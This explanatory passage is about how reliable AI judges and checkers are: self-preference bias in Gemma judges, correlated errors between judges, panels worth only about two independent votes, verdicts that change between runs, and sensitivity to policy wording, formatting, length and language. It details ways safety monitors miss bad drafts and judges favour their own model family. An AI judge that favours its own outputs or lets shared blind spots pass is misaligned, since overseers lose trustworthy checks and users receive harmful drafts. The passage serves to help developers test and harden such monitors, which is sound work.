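Models used as judges can still favour themselves or their own family when they grade against written criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested judges on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against detailed criteria. Judges from Google's Gemma family overrated other Gemma models, and one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points. Meta's Llama models showed no strong preference of this kind. The bias was comparatively low for criteria that are easy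 to verify, such as whether an answer followed an instruction. This is a reason to prefer rules like "must say when to call an ambulance" over rules like "must be considerate".

### Two checkers, one blind spot

A second checker helps only if it catches what the first one misses. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of bad cases that both miss. Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent:

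joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each checker misses 10% of bad drafts, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Bad drafts that both miss | Released, out of 1,000 bad drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

A developer who assumed independence would expect 10 bad drafts to get through. With a correlation of 0.5, the real number would be 55.

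The middle values come from Gorbett and colleagues, who had 15 open models judge true and false claims. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet mixing families hardly changed how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. With one method of reading the verdicts, this happened for 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another, the rates were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer should measure the joint errors of a particular pair instead of assuming that models from different families will make different errors.

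Adding more judges soon stops helping. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families tasks close to the logical check, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By a standard formula, that makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine gave the same answer, it matched the majority of 100 human annotators 91% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when they were unanimous. Li and colleagues tried a panel of 32 judges on the same kind of material, and by this measure it was still equivalent to only about two votes.

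Some of those shared errors may be reasonable minority views, because a third of Kohli's items came from those that people disagreed about most. Rao and Callison-Burch compared Jev, a classifier that returns only probabilities, with three general models that reason before they answer. On Jev's most confident errors, the general models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected if the errors were independent. But where several people had labelled the items, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items that those people disagreed about. It is therefore less certain that the models are wrong in these cases, even though they clearly agree.

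Better models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

Choosing a panel by accuracy alone can make the overlap worse. Li and colleagues found that replacing one or two of the strongest judges in a panel of five or seven with weaker but less similar ones made the panel more diverse and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

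A developer can find some shared errors without any human labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a pair of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. For the epilepsy draft, the claims could be that its facts establish that the colleague will have a seizure, and that its facts do not establish this. The method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written verdicts.

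### One draft, several verdicts

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on the same comparisons between answers, with the randomness setting at zero. On one standard test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, so most of its verdicts were stable and a minority were close to random. In a revision loop, a borderline draft could therefore pass on the second attempt without having improved. Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and reporting an uncertainty range for the rate of changed verdicts.

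The policy's wording can also affect the verdict. Weng and colleagues rewrote a safety policy in ways that three annotators agreed preserved its meaning, and counted how many verdicts on AI agents' actions changed beyond the normal variation between runs. For three of four small judges, moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front changed 6.4% to 9.1% of verdicts. The paper gives 9.1% as the maximum, but its detailed results include 10.4% for Gemini 3 Flash when only the grammar changed.

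The policy did affect these judges' verdicts. When Weng and colleagues deliberately made it more lenient, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". With a larger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, harmless rewording changed no more verdicts than an identical rerun, which changed about 6%.

The epilepsy rule lists its exceptions at the end. A developer who moved them to the top to make the rule easier to read might accidentally change the verdict on the forklift driver. Even a cosmetic edit to the policy is a reason to repeat the test.

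Changes to the draft's appearance can have a similar effect. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) of the research organisation RAND altered texts without changing their meaning. On two of the three test sets, extra blank lines and spaces disrupted the judges' verdicts more than paraphrasing did. But each test used only about ten items, so one changed verdict could move a score by about 10 percentage points.

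Studies disagree on whether judges favor longer answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four judges chose the longer of two summaries in about 74% of the pairs where they had a preference, though it was typically only 13 or 14 words longer. The longer summaries may have contained more information. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests length separately by expanding answers without making them more complete. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred the expanded versions, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on a standard test of chatbot answers. The effect seems to depend on the judge and the task, so a developer has to test for it on the service's own drafts.

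The effect of language is harder to test because someone has to label drafts in each language. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gave six judges the same answers in English and in five translations, along with paraphrases of some answers. On certain points, such as whether an answer contained a warning, the judges were often less consistent across paraphrases than across languages. However, *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) cites research in which judges rated answers more leniently in languages with less training text available. A checker with that tendency would release more bad drafts to users who write in those languages.

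An overall error rate can hide a checker's poor performance in one language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that combine several languages in one reliability figure, and *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) recommends testing both the judge and its instructions in every language before use. Suppose 2% of the hypothetical service's users write in Hindi. A random sample of 1,000 drafts would include about 20 in Hindi, and there would be an 82% chance that none of those was bad. In that case, the sample would not show how many bad Hindi drafts the checker misses, and the developer would need a separate, much larger sample of Hindi drafts to find out.
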